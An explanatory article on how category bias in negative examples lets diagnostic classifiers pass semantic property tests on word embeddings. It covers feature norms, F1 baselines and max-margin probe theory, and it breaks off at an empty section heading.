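# Category bias in negative examples: how classifiers pass property tests without learning the property

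## What a property test is and what its negative examples do

A property test is an experiment that checks whether a computer's representation of a word carries a particular fact about the thing the word names, such as that a raspberry is red or that a table is made of wood. Computational linguists use these tests to find out how much of a word's meaning a program can learn from text alone. The experimenter collects words for things that have the property (positive examples) and words for things that lack it (negative examples), trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then tests it on words that were not in its training set. A good score counts as evidence that the representation encodes the property. Category bias is a fault in the choice of words that arises when the positives and negatives are different kinds of things, such as vehicles on one side and animals and food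 on the other. A classifier can then sort them correctly by kind without any information about the property.

### Words as vectors

The representations under test are embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that each represent one word. A program derives them from the contexts in which the words appear. This approach follows the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who held in the 1950s that the meaning of a word shows in the words around it. Sommerauer (2022), in *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, describes two ways to build the vectors. The older way is to count how often every other word in the vocabulary appears near a given word, perhaps within two words on either side, and use the row of counts as the vector. The newer way is to train a shallow neural network to predict the neighbours of a given word and use the network's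 weights as the vectors. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, test vectors from word2vec, a popular toolkit that works the newer way. Those vectors come from a large body of Google News text and have 300 numbers each.

Nobody can read a property off such a list. No single number in it stands for "red" or "edible", at least not in any way a person can see. What one can do is compare whole vectors, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

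cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of the vector a. Suppose we count only two context words in a toy corpus, "eat" and "ride". *Raspberry* occurs 8 times near "eat" and once near "ride", *strawberry* 6 times and once, and *bicycle* once and 9 times. The cosine of *raspberry* and *strawberry* is then 0.999, and that of *raspberry* and *bicycle* is 0.23. Cosine depends only on the proportions of a word's counts, so the word's overall frequency doesn't affect it.

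A group of words also has a centroid, which is the average of its vectors, number by number. The centroid of *raspberry* (8, 1) and *strawberry* (6, 1) is (7, 1). Words with a high cosine to the centroid resemble the group as a whole, which gives a crude way to guess further members.

Words for one kind of thing lie close together because people write about such things in similar sentences. For example, they write about picking berries, eating them and making jam from them, whichever berry it is. Sommerauer and Fokkens calculated the average cosine between words that share a property. It is 0.55 for things that make music, 0.52 for vegetables, 0.20 for black things and 0.15 for heavy things. Words for instruments and vegetables form tight clusters, while words for black things and heavy things are scattered across the vocabulary, since people talk about a black cat and a black car in very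 different ways.

### The diagnostic classifier

Cosine similarity compares two whole vectors and gives a single number. It can show that the vectors for *strawberry* and *raspberry* are similar, but not whether they are similar because both are fruit, both are red or both are sweet. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is an attempt to test one property at a time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations.

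For a property such as "red", the procedure runs as follows. The experimenter looks up the vector of each word on the list and attaches a label, 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. A common choice of classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number x in the vector by a weight w of its own, adds up the results together with a constant c, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + c))

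If p exceeds one half, the answer is "yes, red". Training adjusts the weights until positives tend to get high probabilities and negatives low ones. Because each dimension has its own weight, the classifier, unlike a cosine comparison, can ignore most of the vector and rely on the few dimensions that separate the two groups. Sommerauer and Fokkens also trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, reasoning that a property might show only in a combination of dimensions.

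The test has to use words the classifier has not seen, because otherwise the classifier could pass by memorizing the labels. With lists of a few hundred words at most, Sommerauer and Fokkens evaluated nearly all their properties by leave-one-out. They trained the classifier on all the words but one, tested it on that word, and repeated this for every word on the list.

Sommerauer states the assumption behind the method, which is that if a vector carries evidence of a property, a classifier should be able to learn to recognise that evidence and label unseen words correctly. An experimenter who sees a high score wants to infer the converse, that correct labels show the evidence is present. That inference also requires that nothing else in the vectors could have produced the same labels. Whether this is true depends on which words are on the list, so using a better classifier can't ensure it.

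### Precision, recall and F1

Most of the scores in this literature are F1 scores, and they need some care. Take a test for "red" with twenty words, ten of them positive. The classifier answers "yes" eight times and is right in six of those cases. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 6/8 or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the positives that it found, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in terms of counts:

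F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP stands for true positives (6 in the example), FP for false positives (2) and FN for false negatives (4). The score is 12/18, or 0.67.

A rule that answers "yes" to every word, without using the vectors, gets the same F1 as the classifier, which got fourteen of the twenty words right. The rule finds all ten positives, so its recall is 1, but half of its answers are wrong, so its precision is 0.5. Its F1 is therefore 20/30, or 0.67.

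If a share b of the words is positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.18 when one word in ten is positive and 0.95 when nine in ten are. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information about individual items maximises its expected F1 by calling every item positive. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) give a medical example in which a classifier recognises 90 of 91 patients and none of 9 healthy people. Its F1 is 0.95. Its Matthews coefficient, a correlation between true and predicted labels that they recommend instead, is −0.03, about what guessing would give.

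The point is a practical one for property tests, because the mix of positives and negatives varies a good deal from one property to the next. For five of the word lists that Sommerauer and Fokkens assembled, the always-yes scores are these:

| Property | Positives | Negatives | F1 of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 142 | 61 | 0.82 |
| dangerous | 177 | 104 | 0.77 |
| red | 29 | 80 | 0.42 |
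| made of wood | 87 | 282 | 0.38 |
| has wheels | 79 | 349 | 0.31 |

An F1 of 0.80 would be worse than useless for "used in cooking" and impressive for "has wheels".

True negatives do not appear in the formula, so negative examples affect the score only when the classifier wrongly accepts them. If the negatives are easy to reject for any reason, even one unrelated to the property, there are few false positives and precision stays near 1. The score is then high even if the classifier has little information about the property.

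### Feature norms as a source of examples

A test needs a few dozen positives and a few dozen negatives for each property. Feature norms appear to supply them. These are lists of the properties that people name when asked to describe a concept, and psychologists use them to study how people organise knowledge about things. The most comprehensive public norms in English, according to Antal and de Almeida's *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (2026), are those that Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005 and the CSLB norms from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain at Cambridge.

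In *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) describe how they collected the second set. They selected 866 concrete concepts and published the 638 they had completed. The 123 participants, all native speakers of British English, worked online, and 30 of them saw each concept. For a word such as *zebra*, a participant chose a linking word from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of*, or an open slot) and typed the rest of the feature. Participants were asked for at least five features per concept. The researchers then merged different wordings of the same feature, such as "is lethal" and "does kill", and kept every feature that at least two people had named, whereas McRae's group had required five people.

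This works well for positive examples. If several people volunteer that a strawberry is red, *strawberry* can safely go on the list of red things. It works less well for negative examples, because a concept can have a property that nobody mentioned. Devereux and colleagues print part of the raw result for *turtle*: 23 of the 30 participants wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims, only 10 that it is an animal, and 5 that it has four legs. Presumably the other twenty didn't doubt that a turtle is an animal, but people name what strikes them as worth naming.

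A missing feature can mean that the property is false of the concept, or only that participants didn't think of it. Sommerauer found 36 concepts in the CSLB norms with the feature "is a bird". Twenty of them, including *duck*, *eagle* and *flamingo*, lack the feature "has two legs". An experimenter who treated every missing feature as false would train the classifier with *duck* as a negative example of "has two legs".

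*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how common such gaps are. The paper notes that most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and little else, but agree when asked that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. The researchers collected features from people in the usual way, kept about 8,200 of them, and had two language models check every feature against every concept. This raised the average number of features per concept from about 20 to about 700, so the models judged the property to be true for roughly one gap in twelve. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these judgements will be wrong, but the models agreed closely with human participants on the pairs where the participants were unanimous.

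Property norms supply positive examples but no verified negatives. Experimenters have had to find negatives by assuming that a concept lacks any property not listed for it, by reasoning from other listed properties, or by asking people directly. Each method selects different things as negatives.

### Red fruits and garden plants

Checking every label removes false negatives but not category bias. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2019) illustrate this bias in *Towards Interpretable, Data-derived Distributional Semantic Representations for Reasoning* with an invented example in which the property is "red", the positives are names of red fruits, and the negatives are names of green garden plants. Sommerauer later gave *strawberry*, *raspberry*, *cherry* and *pomegranate* as the positives and *ivy*, *willow*, *privet* and *beech* as the negatives. All eight labels are correct. A classifier trained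 on a longer list of this kind would very likely do well on unseen fruits and shrubs.

Colour is only one difference between the two groups. The fruits are sweet, juicy foods, many of them are berries, and recipes often combine them. The plants tend to be shrubs, garden centres sell them, and they are not used in cooking. Any of these differences, or a mixture of several, would be enough to sort the words. Devereux and colleagues describe a category as a set of features that reliably occur together across concepts, as wings, feathers and egg-laying do in birds. Two lists drawn from two categories will therefore differ in many features at once. The target property may be one of them, or the vectors may not represent it at all.

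Sommerauer and colleagues expect writers to say little about the colour of a lemon, because readers already know it, and to say more about what people do with lemons. If they are right, the text used to build word vectors may contain plenty of evidence that cherries are food and hardly any that they are red. The classifier would still score high by recognizing fruit, and an experimenter would be wrong to conclude from that score that the vectors encode redness.

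The score cannot distinguish the competing rules, because they give identical answers on these words. "Is it red?", "Is it a fruit?" and "Do people eat it?" all accept the four fruits and reject the four plants, so each has an F1 of 1. Holding words back for testing changes nothing as long as those words are also red fruits and green shrubs. The rules can be told apart only on words for which they predict different labels. Elsewhere in her thesis, Sommerauer mentions *blood* as a red thing, and *blueberry*, *blackcurrant* and *water* as things that are not red. With these four added to the list, the rule "Is it a fruit?" misses *blood* and wrongly accepts *blueberry* and *blackcurrant*. Its F1 drops to 0.73, while "Is it red?" still gets every word right.

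## Why a classifier learns the category when negatives come from few categories

In the list of red fruits and garden plants, category predicts every label. Most real lists have several categories on each side and some overlap between them, so category predicts the labels less reliably. One can still calculate the score of a classifier that used only each word's category. A score on a property test counts as evidence that a classifier learned the property only if it beats that baseline.

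### The category-only baseline

A classifier that knows only the category must give the same answer for every word in a category. It does best by giving whichever answer is right more often there. If category c contains p_c positives and n_c negatives, the classifier gets the larger of these two numbers right. Over a list of N words, its accuracy is

best category-only accuracy = Σ_c max(p_c, n_c) / N

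This example uses an invented list for "made of wood", about as long as the one Sommerauer and Fokkens used for this property. Many of its negatives are animals and food, a fault they noticed in their own list.

| Category | Made of wood | Not made of wood | Best single answer | Words right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | 40 | 0 | yes | 40 |
| instruments | 25 | 0 | yes | 25 |
| tools | 15 | 30 | no | 30 |
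| animals | 0 | 140 | no | 140 |
| food | 0 | 110 | no | 110 |
| all | 80 | 280 | | 345 |

The category rule gets 345 of 360 words right, an accuracy of 0.96. It accepts 65 of the 80 wooden things and nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.81 and its F1 0.90. Answering "yes" to everything would give an F1 of 0.36. A classifier that identified every material correctly would differ from the category rule only on the fifteen wooden tools.

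Suppose the 280 negatives are replaced with 80 non-wooden things in the same proportions as the positives (40 pieces of furniture, 25 instruments and 15 tools). Half the words in each category then name wooden things, so the best category-only accuracy is 80/160, or 0.50, which is chance. Knowledge of materials could now correct 80 answers instead of 15, although the list is less than half as long. The F1 baseline doesn't fall as far, because answering "yes" to everything still gives 0.67, which is a good reason to report accuracy alongside F1 on a balanced list.

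The baseline also depends on how finely one divides the categories. Splitting "tools" into garden tools and workshop tools can raise the baseline but never lower it, and the baseline reaches 1 if every word has its own category. Experimenters therefore need to choose the categories before they look at the scores.

### Splitting the information in two

Information theory gives a more general account. Let X be a word's vector, Y its label and C its category. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing the vector reduces one's uncertainty about the label. If the vector determines the category, this amount splits into two parts:

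I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)

I(C;Y) is the information the category alone gives about the label, and I(X;Y|C) is what the vector adds once the category is known. By the chain rule for information, their sum is the information the vector and category together give about the label. When the category can be read from the vector, it adds no further information, so the sum equals I(X;Y).

An ordinary probe score reflects the whole sum, and only the last term is evidence for the property beyond category. In the invented list, the uncertainty about the label is 0.76 bits per word. Category removes 0.65 of them, or 85 per cent. The remaining 0.11 bits all concern the tools, and they are the most that any vector could add. In the balanced version the uncertainty is 1 bit, category removes none of it, and the whole bit is available for the property. (A method called conditional probing tries to measure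 the last term directly.)

Even I(X;Y|C) may include information about things other than the property. If the wooden tools were mostly kitchen tools and the others mostly workshop tools, a classifier could sort them by that distinction rather than by material. Conditioning on C removes only the influence of the categories the experimenter defined.

### Reading the category from a vector

*Probing for Semantic Classes* (Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues, 2019) tested how well classifiers can recover a word's category from its vector. The researchers used Wikipedia links to assign nouns to 34 broad classes, including living thing, food, person and disease. A link from "apple", for example, may lead to the page on the fruit or the page on the company. They trained word vectors on the same text, then trained a separate classifier for each class on 44,250 words and tested it on another 44,250.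 With ordinary word vectors, logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.76 and a small neural network reached 0.80, compared with 0.27 for random guessing in proportion to class size.

These scores probably understate how easily a classifier can recover the category in a typical property test. Half of the words belonged to more than one class, as "apple" does, and the classifiers had to find every class, including those that account for only a few of a word's occurrences. The classifiers did best on words with a single class. The concepts in the CSLB norms mostly have one meaning, so their categories should be easier to recover.

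The neural network beat logistic regression throughout, so Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that a linear rule cannot fully separate the classes. The split therefore holds only approximately for real vectors. The exact version subtracts a third term, I(C;Y|X), which is the information the category C still gives about the label Y once the vector X is known.

### Why testing on unseen words does not help

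Leave-one-out testing removes the test word from the training set but keeps the rest of its category. When *badger* is the test word in the invented list, the other 139 animals are still in the training set, all labeled "not made of wood". Removing one word doesn't change the majority answer in any of the five categories, so the category rule also scores 0.96 under leave-one-out.

On the balanced list, the category rule scores 0 under leave-one-out. Removing a wooden chair leaves 39 wooden and 40 non-wooden pieces of furniture, so the majority answer for furniture becomes "no", which is wrong for the chair. The same happens with every other word. A probe that relies on category could therefore score well below 0.50 on such a list, and an experimenter should not draw conclusions from that.

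A stricter test would remove the test word's whole category from training. Sommerauer and Fokkens planned to do this once they had a larger dataset, because their lists were too short to divide that way.

### Why the classifier uses the category even when the property is there

A category rule could do well on such a list. Even if the vectors also encode the property, a classifier trained with logistic regression is unlikely to learn the property and ignore everything else, because of how the method works.

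Training usually starts with all weights at zero, so that every word has a probability of one half. The first correction to the weights is proportional to

Σ_i (y_i − ½) x_i

where x_i is the vector of word i and y_i is its label, 1 or 0. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this sum points from the average negative vector to the average positive vector. Every dimension on which the two averages differ gets a weight, whatever the reason for the difference. If the positives are furniture and the negatives are animals, that includes dimensions that reflect eating, breeding and being for sale in shops. Later steps adjust these weights, but nothing in the procedure removes a weight that helps with the training words.

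The usual penalty on large weights also favors learning the category. The standard version, which is the default in the software that Sommerauer and Fokkens used, is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that one dimension encodes wood and ten others encode the difference between furniture and animals, and that all eleven are +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. To give the positives a score of 2, the wood dimension alone would need a weight of 2, for a penalty of 4. Spreading the weight evenly over the eleven dimensions gives the same score with a penalty of 0.36, and wood then contributes one eleventh of the score.

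In this example the category is as reliable a guide as the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can mix in other features even when they are less reliable and accuracy has nothing to gain from them. Their result concerns max-margin classifiers, which are linear rules that put the boundary between the two groups as far as possible from the nearest training points. They assume a vector, centred on zero, that meets three conditions:

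- It divides cleanly into two blocks of dimensions. One block, z_p, contains the features that change when the target concept changes, and the other, z_m, contains features of something else.
- A linear rule that uses only z_p can label every training example correctly.
- For the examples closest to the boundary of the best such rule, a linear rule that uses only z_m also gives the correct labels.

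Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier always gives some weight to z_m.

Suppose, for example, that each word has two numbers, the first for wood and the second for belonging to a typically wooden category. *Chair* is (1, 1), *badger* is (−1, −1) and *mallet*, a wooden tool, is (3, −1). A rule with weights (1, 0) uses only wood and classifies all three correctly, with *chair* and *badger* at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A rule with weights (0.8, 0.6), which have the same overall length, increases that distance to 1.4. Category counts against *mallet*, but its wood score is high enough to keep it on the correct side, at a distance of 1.8. The mixed rule has the larger margin, so the max-margin classifier cannot be the one that uses only wood. The general proof works in the same way. Tilting the pure rule slightly towards z_m moves the nearest points further from the boundary,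 because category adds more distance than the reduced weight on the property removes. Points further out can lose some distance without becoming the nearest.

The result is also relevant to logistic regression, which approaches the max-margin solution as training continues if a linear rule can separate the training data and there is no penalty on the weights. The data in property tests are usually separable. A linear rule with 300 weights and a constant can fit any labels on up to 301 words, unless their vectors happen to line up in some special way, and most of the lists in the 2018 experiments were shorter than that.

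Kumar and colleagues also proved that when z_p is a single dimension, the third condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so the classifier ignores the other features if they fail to sort the examples nearest the boundary. For a property test, this suggests that which words are hardest to classify matters more than how many words are on the list. A few words for steel tables, with vectors close to those of wooden objects, could do more to stop a classifier from using "furniture" than another hundred animal words.

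### Evidence from trained models

The conditions of the proof are idealised, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on three real text datasets and a synthetic one. In one of the real datasets, the main task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" occur more often in contradictions. The researchers trained a language model on this task using only pairs without negation words, so that its representation would carry no usable information about negation, and then trained a probe to detect negation in it. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, its accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The accuracy rose as they increased the correlation, although the representation contained no more information about negation. Anyone who saw only the higher scores would have concluded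 that the model encodes negation.

They also tried to delete the concept by repeatedly training a probe for it and removing the direction the probe found. The model did not use negation to recognise contradictions, so deleting a direction that encoded only negation should not have reduced its accuracy. But its accuracy on contradictions eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy on the main task fell below 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned much of the main task along with the concept.

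The proof shows that the weight on other features is not zero, but not how large it is. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) give an idea of its size in an image-recognition network. For a concept such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that the probe had misclassified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to tell these from other horse-free images. Over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes recognised the true concept with an average accuracy of 81 per cent. The second probes, trained without any examples of it, reached 74 per cent, where chance is 50.

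The two kinds of probe found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The method itself produces some of that similarity, because the second probe's positives are the first probe's mistakes. The accuracies are stronger evidence, since they show that the things that tend to appear with a horse in a photograph are enough to find most of the horses.

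### Three arrangements of examples

The problem has to be fixed in the word list. Sommerauer and colleagues distinguish three ways to arrange positives and negatives, and the table below extends their example of flying.

| Arrangement | Can fly | Cannot fly | Some rules that sort all six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many differences | seagull, sparrow, eagle | table, bicycle, strawberry | flies; is a bird; has feathers; is an animal |
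| Diverse classes | seagull, airplane, bee | table, spoon, strawberry | flies; has wings |
| Near-identical pairs | seagull, sparrow, eagle | penguin, ostrich, emu | flies; lives wild in Europe |

Sommerauer points out in the thesis that a classifier can reach the correct answer in several ways when the positive and negative examples differ in many respects. Ideally, positives from diverse classes share only the target property, and near-identical pairs of positives and negatives differ only in that property.

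A dataset with varied positives also needs negatives that resemble the positives, because either alone can leave the classifier another rule to learn. A gull, an airplane and a bee have little in common, but all three have wings, so adding *penguin* to the negatives shows whether the classifier has learned "has wings" instead of "flies". The six birds are alike in most respects, but the flightless ones are also foreign to Europe, and European writers may well describe them differently for that reason. Adding *airplane* to the positives shows whether the classifier has learned that difference instead. Sommerauer and colleagues therefore designed their dataset to include both kinds of example.

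A classifier can still succeed on a diverse list by learning categories. The six words in the diverse list come from six categories, so the baseline formula gives a best category-only accuracy of 1. Such a list is still useful under leave-one-out, because holding out a word removes its whole category from training and leaves a category rule no basis for classifying it. A list of thirty birds, thirty aircraft and thirty flying insects would lose that advantage, since a classifier could learn the three categories one by one, an outcome Sommerauer warns about. Each large category has to contain both positives and negatives to rule this out.

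Both ideas are still in use. To probe whether a language model represents truth, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) pools statements about cities, counterfactual statements and Spanish–English translations, so that knowledge of geography alone is not enough to classify them. For toxicity, it pairs each toxic sentence with a polite rewording on the same topic. According to the paper, the probe then isolates the intent to harm. That claim seems too strong, since the two sentences will usually also differ in how many rude words they contain.

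### The objection from inheritance

One could object that knowing something's category amounts to knowing its properties. Someone who learns that a wren is a small bird will conclude that it flies, without needing a separate fact about wrens. Likewise, a vector that encodes "bird" seems to contain all the information needed to tell whether the animal flies.

The design of *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) partly supports the objection. The paper studies language models trained on sentences of made-up words, such as "bisder gruffles deakly". Each sentence links an entity to one of its properties. No sentence names a category, so categories exist only as patterns in which entities share which properties. The paper treats a label like "is an animal" as formally another shared property. If a category is only a set of properties, a vector that encodes the category would seem to encode those properties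 too.

Knowing a thing's category and knowing its properties lead to different answers about exceptions. A classifier that can extract only "bird" from the vector for *penguin* will label penguins as able to fly, while one that can extract information about flight will label them as unable to. When a property varies within a category, I(X;Y|C) can be greater than zero, and a test can show whether it is.

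The objection holds when every member of a category has the property and nothing else does. All living birds have feathers and no other living animals do, so no list of living animals could separate "has feathers" from "is a bird". The objection is much weaker for wood, because not all furniture is wooden. Anyone who inferred the material from the category would be wrong about every steel shelf, but the first version of the invented list contains no steel shelves, so that mistake would never lower the score.

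*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) argues that closeness between vectors doesn't show which shared properties produced it. So if embeddings and feature norms place the same concepts close together, that doesn't show that the embeddings contain the properties listed in the norms.

They support this with an experiment on the 541 concepts in McRae's norms. They replaced each concept's categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building, and kept its other properties. The F1 for predicting a concept's properties from its embedding fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a few of a concept's roughly thirteen listed properties are categories. The argument about similarity holds without this experiment.

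Exceptions need some care because they are often unusual members of their category in other ways too. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) cites the psychologist Steven Sloman's finding that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even when people agree that both are birds. In the four language models the paper tested, such judgements also followed the similarity between the nouns, which explained many of the models' errors.

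A classifier that had learned "typical bird" would therefore correctly reject *penguin* without any information about flight. Bats are a better test of that rule because they fly but are not birds. The kakapo, a parrot that cannot fly, is also a better test if its vector resembles those of other parrots.

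## How the negatives were chosen in feature-norm studies, and the 2018 comparison

Studies that tested word vectors against feature norms often had no step where someone could deliberately add a negative such as "kakapo", which can expose a classifier that has only learned "parrot". The experimenters took positives from the norms and chose negatives by a rule, such as counting every concept not listed with the property, reasoning from other listed properties, or drawing words at random. These rules produce different errors, some of which raise the score while others lower it.

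### Counting unlisted properties as absent

The simplest rule treats a concept as a negative example of every feature the norms don't list for it. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, count 638 concepts and 2,725 features in the CSLB norms, with an average of 16 features per concept. Participants' answers therefore cover 0.6 per cent of the possible concept-feature pairs, and the rule labels the other 99.4 per cent as negatives.

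Many of these negatives are false. Of the 36 birds in the CSLB norms, 18 lack "is an animal", including *falcon*, and 20 lack "has two legs". A classifier that correctly labelled all 36 as animals would get a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 on these birds. If it correctly labelled all of them as having two legs, its F1 would be 0.62.

Category bias raises scores, but false negatives lower them because correct answers are counted as mistakes. False negatives also interfere with training. For example, *falcon* lacks the label "animal", but its vector resembles those of birds that have the label, so the classifier is trained to separate them by a difference that doesn't exist.

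Suresh and colleagues had language models fill the gaps in a set of norms, and the results suggest how much structure was missing. Of the features that people had volunteered, 78 per cent were listed for only one concept. After the models had checked every pair of concept and feature, only 5 per cent were. To test whether the added features matched people's judgements, the researchers picked 1,424 sets of three concepts for which the original and completed norms disagreed about which of two concepts was more similar to the third. For example, the completed norms place *accordion* closer to *flute* than to *geyser*, and the original norms do the opposite. When 31 students made these choices, the majority answer matched the completed norms in 86 per cent of cases.

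The gaps in the CSLB norms are probably smaller than that, because thirty people saw each concept. Suresh and colleagues had 50 participants, who each saw at most 75 of the 786 words, so an average of fewer than five people saw each word.

### Conclusions from studies that used the norms' gaps

In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (2015), Dana Rubinstein and colleagues took both their positive and negative examples from McRae's norms. They tested four kinds of word vectors. All four scored comparatively high on taxonomic properties, which name a category, such as "is a bird" or "is clothing". Scores were considerably lower for attributes such as colours and shapes.

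Lucy and Gauthier asked whether word vectors lack the kind of knowledge that people get through their senses. They used McRae's norms to form a hypothesis and the CSLB norms to test it. For each of the 775 CSLB features that applied to at least five concepts, they trained a logistic regression on 597 concepts and counted every unlisted concept as a negative. A feature with 20 positives then has 577 negatives. To stop the classifiers from overfitting, they set the penalty on large weights separately for each feature, choosing the value λ that maximised

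L(λ) = mean of log p(yes) over positives + mean of log p(no) over negatives

where the classifier predicts each concept after training on all the others. Because both groups contribute an average, a single positive counts 29 times as much as a single negative in this example. Reweighting of this kind deals with the imbalance between the classes, but it can't correct a wrong label.

Lucy and Gauthier ran the test on the Google News word2vec vectors and on two sets from GloVe, another method for building word vectors. With word2vec, the median F1 was higher for taxonomic and functional features than for perceptual ones, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 7 to 21 points out of 100. The interval was 8 to 24 points for GloVe vectors from a large web crawl and −1 to 16 for those from Wikipedia and news text, so in the last case the difference could be zero. Lucy and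 Gauthier conclude that word vectors lack basic features of perceptual meaning, and they call this worrying for language models.

Lucy and Gauthier acknowledge that the vectors may look worse than they are, in every category of feature, because the norms contain only what participants thought to mention. Features that scored badly with word2vec also tended to score badly with the web-crawl GloVe vectors (a correlation of 0.83), although the two sets of vectors come from different methods and different texts. Lucy and Gauthier could not tell whether both sets lack the same information or the norms are missing concepts for those features.

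Their examples also suggest that category may help explain the scores. "Is a boat", "is a tool" and "is seafood" scored above 0.50. Many of the high-scoring visual features were parts typical of a category, such as "has legs" and "has an engine". "Is triangular" and "is curved", which apply to a few members of many categories, scored below 0.50. Scores may depend on whether a property follows category boundaries or cuts across them, and only partly on whether people know it by sight or in other ways.

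Results from vectors built out of pictures support this reading. Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, compared vectors from text, from images and from both. They also made sparse versions, in which most of the numbers are zero. They too used the CSLB norms, counted unlisted properties as untrue and reweighted the two classes. They divided the concepts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Some of their average F1 scores are these:

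| Vectors | Taxonomic | Functional | Visual | Encyclopedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text only (GloVe) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| images only | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| text and images, sparse | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Derby and colleagues conclude that sparse vectors built from both text and images best predict what people know about things. These vectors scored highest on four of the five types of property, but their lead over ordinary combined vectors was small. Across all properties, the best sparse combined vectors scored 0.39 and the best ordinary ones scored 0.38.

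In the image-only row, vectors made from pictures did much better on taxonomic properties than on visual ones. This is partly because the network that produced them had learned to name objects in photographs, and because when a label had fewer than 1,000 pictures, the vector drew on pictures of the broader category above it. Even so, the low scores for visual properties can't be due only to writers seldom mentioning colours and shapes, since these vectors should then have done best on visual properties.

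The scores in the table are also far below those of Lucy and Gauthier, who report typical values from 0.61 for a group of foods to 0.82 for books. They describe leave-one-out only as a way of choosing the penalty. If they then calculated F1 on concepts the classifiers had trained on, that would account for some of the difference.

A short companion study, *Representation of Word Meaning in the Intermediate Projection Layer* (2018), supports the same conclusion. For each noun, Derby and colleagues ran 100 sentences through a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. They averaged the model's internal state just before the noun to make one vector and just after it to make another, then repeated the property test on the CSLB norms. The vectors from before the noun predicted its properties better than those from after it, although the model had not yet processed the noun.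 A sentence that begins "she peeled the" narrows the next word to fruit and vegetables without identifying it. Predicting the category of the next word may therefore be enough to achieve much of the score, although some contexts will also have mentioned the property itself.

### Choosing negatives by logical exclusion

With logical exclusion, researchers avoid false negatives by inferring which properties a word lacks from those participants listed for it. If participants listed *raspberry* as food, and food does not have wheels, then *raspberry* is a true negative for "has wheels". Sommerauer and Fokkens used this method for most of their 2018 word lists, and both checked the results by hand.

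The labels are reliable, but the words used as negatives come from few categories. For "has wheels", they were food, animals and plants. "Is food" can rule out wheels only because no food has them. Any property used to rule out a target property must apply only to things that lack it, and in practice such properties are category names.

This raises the category-only baseline. Each category that exclusion adds to the list contains no positives, so a classifier that knows the category gets every one of the new words right. If the list had N words and a category-only accuracy of A, then adding m words from such categories changes it to

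(A·N + m) / (N + m)

The balanced wood list in the previous section had 160 words and a category-only accuracy of 0.50. Adding 200 animals and foods raises the accuracy to 0.78, and adding 640 raises it to 0.90.

The method also misses the most useful negatives. A steel shelf is a good negative for "made of wood", and participants might well list it as "made of metal". But a hammer is usually made of both, so "made of metal" does not rule out "made of wood", and someone has to judge the shelf individually.

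### Drawing negatives at random

Randomly drawn negatives come from many categories, but few of them resemble the positives. Suppose that 24 of the 36 birds in the CSLB norms have some property and that no other concept does. An experimenter who draws five negatives for every positive takes 120 concepts from the remaining 614, of which twelve are birds. On average, two or three of the 120 will be birds. Labelling every bird as positive and everything else as negative then gives an F1 of about 0.95.

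Random pairs do not always have clear labels either. Suresh and colleagues showed people randomly chosen pairs of a concept and a feature, such as *alligator* and "has ears", and collected at least five judgements of each. People were unanimous on only 6,122 of 10,545 pairs. Anyone who draws negatives at random without checking them will label some disputed pairs "no".

### The design of the 2018 study

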